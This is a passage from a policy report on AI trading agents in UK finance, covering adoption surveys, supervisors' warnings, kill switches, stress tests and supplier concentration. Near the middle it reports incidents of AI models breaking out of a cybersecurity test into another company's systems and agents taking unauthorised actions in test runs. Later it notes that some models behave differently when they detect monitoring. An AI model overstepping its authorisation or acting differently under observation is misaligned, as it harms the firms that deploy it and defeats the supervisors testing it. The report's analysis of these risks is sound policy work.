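The most useful recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the survey drew 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Of these firms, 105 completed the full version, which asked about AI agents in detail.

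| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any use | 80% |
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting, with human approval for some steps | 22% |
| Acting with little human involvement | 2% |
| Sensitive tasks such as executing trades, now or within a year | 9% at most |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two, and 9 per cent is about nine. The most common agents helped staff with office work or wrote software. Very few of the agents that British firms use therefore resemble the language-model traders in experiments, which choose their own trades.

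Live markets may still contain many learning traders. The Dutch regulator found regularly re-estimated forecasting models at most of the trading firms it studied, and a firm would probably not count such a model as an "AI agent" in a questionnaire. The published figures also do not show how many firms use reinforcement-learning traders in live markets.

Firms' plans may understate how quickly use will grow. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75 per cent of firms used AI of some kind and another 10 per cent planned to within three years. Two years later, the share using AI was already 86 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different respondents, but it gives no reason to treat the 9 per cent for sensitive tasks as an upper limit.

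### What the survey leaves out

A small share of firms can do a large share of the trading. If 98 firms each do 0.5 per cent of the trading in a market and two others do the rest, those two do 51 per cent of the trading but would count as 2 per cent of firms in the survey.

The answers are also self-reported, and 91 of the 196 firms did not complete the full survey. The share of all respondents with agents would be 43 per cent instead of 80 if none of those 91 firms used them, and 89 per cent if all of them did.

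The survey excludes many firms that trade British assets, including foreign hedge funds and private trading firms that British regulators do not supervise. The Bank occasionally meets firms outside its remit, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. These meetings can alert the Bank to a new practice but are a poor way to measure how common it is.

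Cryptocurrency markets are probably the largest gap, because anyone can run a trading bot on many exchanges without a licence. The six language models that traded with real money in the Alpha Arena contest would not appear in a survey of regulated firms. Small investment strategies can also escape notice. In slides for a talk on the simulated market in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira mentions live language-model strategies with 50 million under management, presumably in dollars, which is far too little to move a large market.

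### Evidence from other countries and large firms

The widest international survey here is the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. It covers 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators across 151 jurisdictions, and its partners include the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements. The centre found that 52 per cent of finance firms use agentic AI, according to a news story carried by Euronext. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon on what seems to be the same survey, says that about 21 per cent have moved beyond pilot projects.

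The British figure of 80 per cent is higher, but the surveys took place at different times and questioned different kinds of firms. In the 52 and 21 per cent figures, an agent that answers customers' questions counts as much as one that sells bonds, so neither figure measures trading.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater say they do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The firms presumably mean the newer AI agents, since large trading firms have long used algorithms that send orders without human approval.

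Human control does not rule out synchronised trading. If analysts at ten firms ask the same language model about a share and all follow its advice to sell, the firms will sell together even though a person approved each sale. Trading falls during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors rely on such advice. The 80 per cent of British firms whose agents support human decisions may therefore matter more for joint selling than the 2 per cent whose agents have broad autonomy. Predatory trading, however, depends on fast responses to other traders' orders, which a program that only gives advice can't make.

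### What supervisors have seen and what they fear

British officials have found little autonomous trading. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that looks for threats to the whole financial system. In October 2025, he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* by Les Commons of MNI. Breeden wrote in her April 2026 letter that financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. In June, she said in a speech that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

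Their warnings about the future have become more specific. In 2025, Hall mentioned herding and closer links between important sectors, such as trading in British government bonds. In November 2026, he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the committee considered what could happen if many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

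These warnings rest mainly on how fast AI is improving, on firms' plans to use more of it, and on failures to control it in other settings. Breeden cited measurements showing that the length of software task the latest models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, refers to recent incidents that show how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents.

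*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes two incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. In July, OpenAI reported that models taking a cybersecurity test had exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broken into part of another company's systems. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Both incidents give good reason to doubt that a firm can keep an agent within its instructions, but neither involved trading, so they are not evidence that agents would sell at the same time.

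The November report does describe hedge funds, though not AI agents, selling together. Highly leveraged funds with similar strategies trade in many government bond markets. Market participants gave the Bank of England information suggesting that such funds had helped push up French bond yields by selling as they reduced their borrowing. The effect on other markets was limited, and British government bonds kept trading normally. The Bank's warning about AI agents is still a scenario, unlike its warning about leveraged funds in a severe crisis, which extends something that has already happened on a smaller scale.

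### Switching off AI traders

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. A switch that stopped all trading would work like existing circuit breakers and carry the same risk that traders rush to sell before it takes effect. Brunnermeier thinks AI traders could make this rush worse, or trigger a halt on purpose to shut out their rivals.

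A kill switch that stopped only AI traders would let people continue to trade, but it would remove buyers as well as sellers. It could also leave firms with half-finished hedges and lead to margin calls. Brunnermeier calls the kill switch partly an illusion, because a market that depends on AI traders for liquidity may be unable to function without them. Regulators would also need to know which orders came from AI, and firms do not generally label them.

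His main alternative is to divide the market in advance. One venue would handle slow, simple orders and another fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue failed, regulators could close it and move essential trading to the other. Keeping a venue for people would also preserve their trading skills. The drawback is lower liquidity on ordinary days, since buyers on one venue cannot trade with sellers on the other.

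Separation might protect investors less than this suggests. A lender that values a fund's shares at the latest price will make a margin call when that price falls, whichever venue it comes from. Traders who buy on one venue and sell on the other would also spread a price fall between the venues, as they did between futures and shares in 2010. Separate venues would need a limit on such trading, or an agreement on which price lenders should use.

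A simpler safeguard is to require a person to approve large trades. Brunnermeier points out that people asked for approval too often will give it automatically, and that someone who can't understand the agent's reasons approves blindly. Breeden also considers it unrealistic for a person to check everything an agent does.

### Stress tests with AI traders

In a report on AI in finance, the Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. Breeden replied that the Bank was studying AI scenarios and would use them in its wider programme of stress tests.

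The Bank already runs multi-round exercises in which financial firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn what the others would do, and respond again. These exercises can reveal dangers that a test of one firm would miss, such as joint selling by funds with the same leverage limit.

With AI traders, supervisors could run the programs against one another instead of asking their owners what they would do. Project Logos, the Bank's joint research with BIS and the German central bank, is a step towards this. The project, still in progress in June 2026, will compare language-model fund managers with rule-based ones under the same conditions, look for what makes their decisions alike, and explore ways to change their behaviour. Breeden mentions the possibility of giving trading agents public goals as well as private ones. For example, a market-making agent's reward might include a penalty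 for withdrawing its orders during a crash, though its owner would then bear larger losses.

Brunnermeier also wants stress tests to include a scenario that accounts for the mix of AI traders in the market. But he warns that results from simulated markets may change when a developer updates a model or a firm rewrites its instructions. Some models have also behaved differently in experiments when they could detect monitoring, so an agent that holds its shares in a recognisable stress test might still sell them in a real crash.

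### Monitoring shared suppliers

Firms could also fail together because they depend on the same suppliers. DIGIT reports that in the British survey, outside companies provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35 per cent in 2024, and that three companies accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. According to 凤凰网, only 24 per cent of firms said they understood the outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances about safety.

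Two firms can rent computers from the same cloud provider and run entirely different trading programs on them. If the provider's systems fail, both firms may stop posting orders, which reduces liquidity but does not make them sell. A faulty update to a model that both firms use is more likely to cause joint selling, because their programs keep trading and make the same mistake. To measure the risk of joint selling, supervisors therefore need to know which models and versions firms use for trading.

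British law lets the Treasury place important suppliers under direct supervision as "critical third parties". MPs wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. It had designated none when Breeden wrote to the MPs in April. A group of firms and experts set up by the Bank and the FCA is also studying dependence on a few model providers.

Brunnermeier suggests requiring firms to use different AI designs, citing the finding that Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models in a simulated mutual fund. The evidence for such a rule is mixed. In one experiment, language models from different developers still made correlated trades. In Kohli's simulation, dividing clients among more providers did not reduce the worst falls.

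### Making official decisions unpredictable

Brunnermeier's case for randomisation rests on what he calls asymmetric understanding, meaning that AI agents can predict people much better than people can predict them. Central banks have often been deliberately vague about whether they would rescue a market, so that traders don't rely on help. Brunnermeier argues that this will stop working because AI agents can infer the hidden rule from a central bank's past decisions, and that only truly random decisions would leave them nothing to infer.

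Suppose some funds can build bond positions so large that their collapse would threaten the market. The funds gain 10 if the central bank steps in and lose 20 if it does not. If their programs learn that it always steps in once prices fall 5 per cent, the funds will build positions large enough to cause such a fall. If the central bank decides by tossing a coin instead, the positions lose 5 on average, and more data will not help the programs predict what it will do. The positions are profitable on average only if the chance that the central bank steps in is above two thirds.

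This idea works only if the central bank would accept the result of the coin toss in a real crisis. Brunnermeier himself says that central banks can't credibly promise to refuse help. Traders who expect the bank to ignore a toss that went against a rescue would treat a rescue as certain.

Randomness is easier to use in ordinary trading. Brunnermeier suggests holding auctions at random times and publishing less detailed data, to make it harder for programs to identify and quickly punish a rival that breaks a tacit agreement. That would weaken the price-trigger strategy that Q-learning speculators learned in simulations. Auctions may also discourage predatory trading.

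He describes his proposals as speculative preparation for an extreme case, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers.

### Is it too early for new rules?

The case against new rules is that so few firms let AI agents trade that regulators would have to guess what to prohibit. Existing rules already make firms responsible for their models, whatever technology they use. In April 2026, Breeden defended this approach as flexible and said the industry had welcomed it. She also reported that many respondents to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, though firms have an interest in giving that answer.

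MPs on the Treasury Committee disagreed, saying the authorities' position exposed the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", according to Maddock-Jones in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. Breeden rejected their description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". But by June she was saying that the existing rules had not been designed for autonomous agents. The news story carried by Euronext called this a potential shift. In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA has since set out what it expects of firms that develop or use such agents.

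The limited use of learning agents is a good argument against dividing markets or banning particular designs now, since both would impose definite costs to prevent a harm that researchers have seen only in simulations. It is a much weaker argument against collecting data and running tests, because firms could adopt trading agents before supervisors have built simulations and agreed on what firms should report. Limits on leverage do not have to wait for better evidence about AI, because they reduce forced sales whether a person, a fixed rule or a learning program chose the trades.
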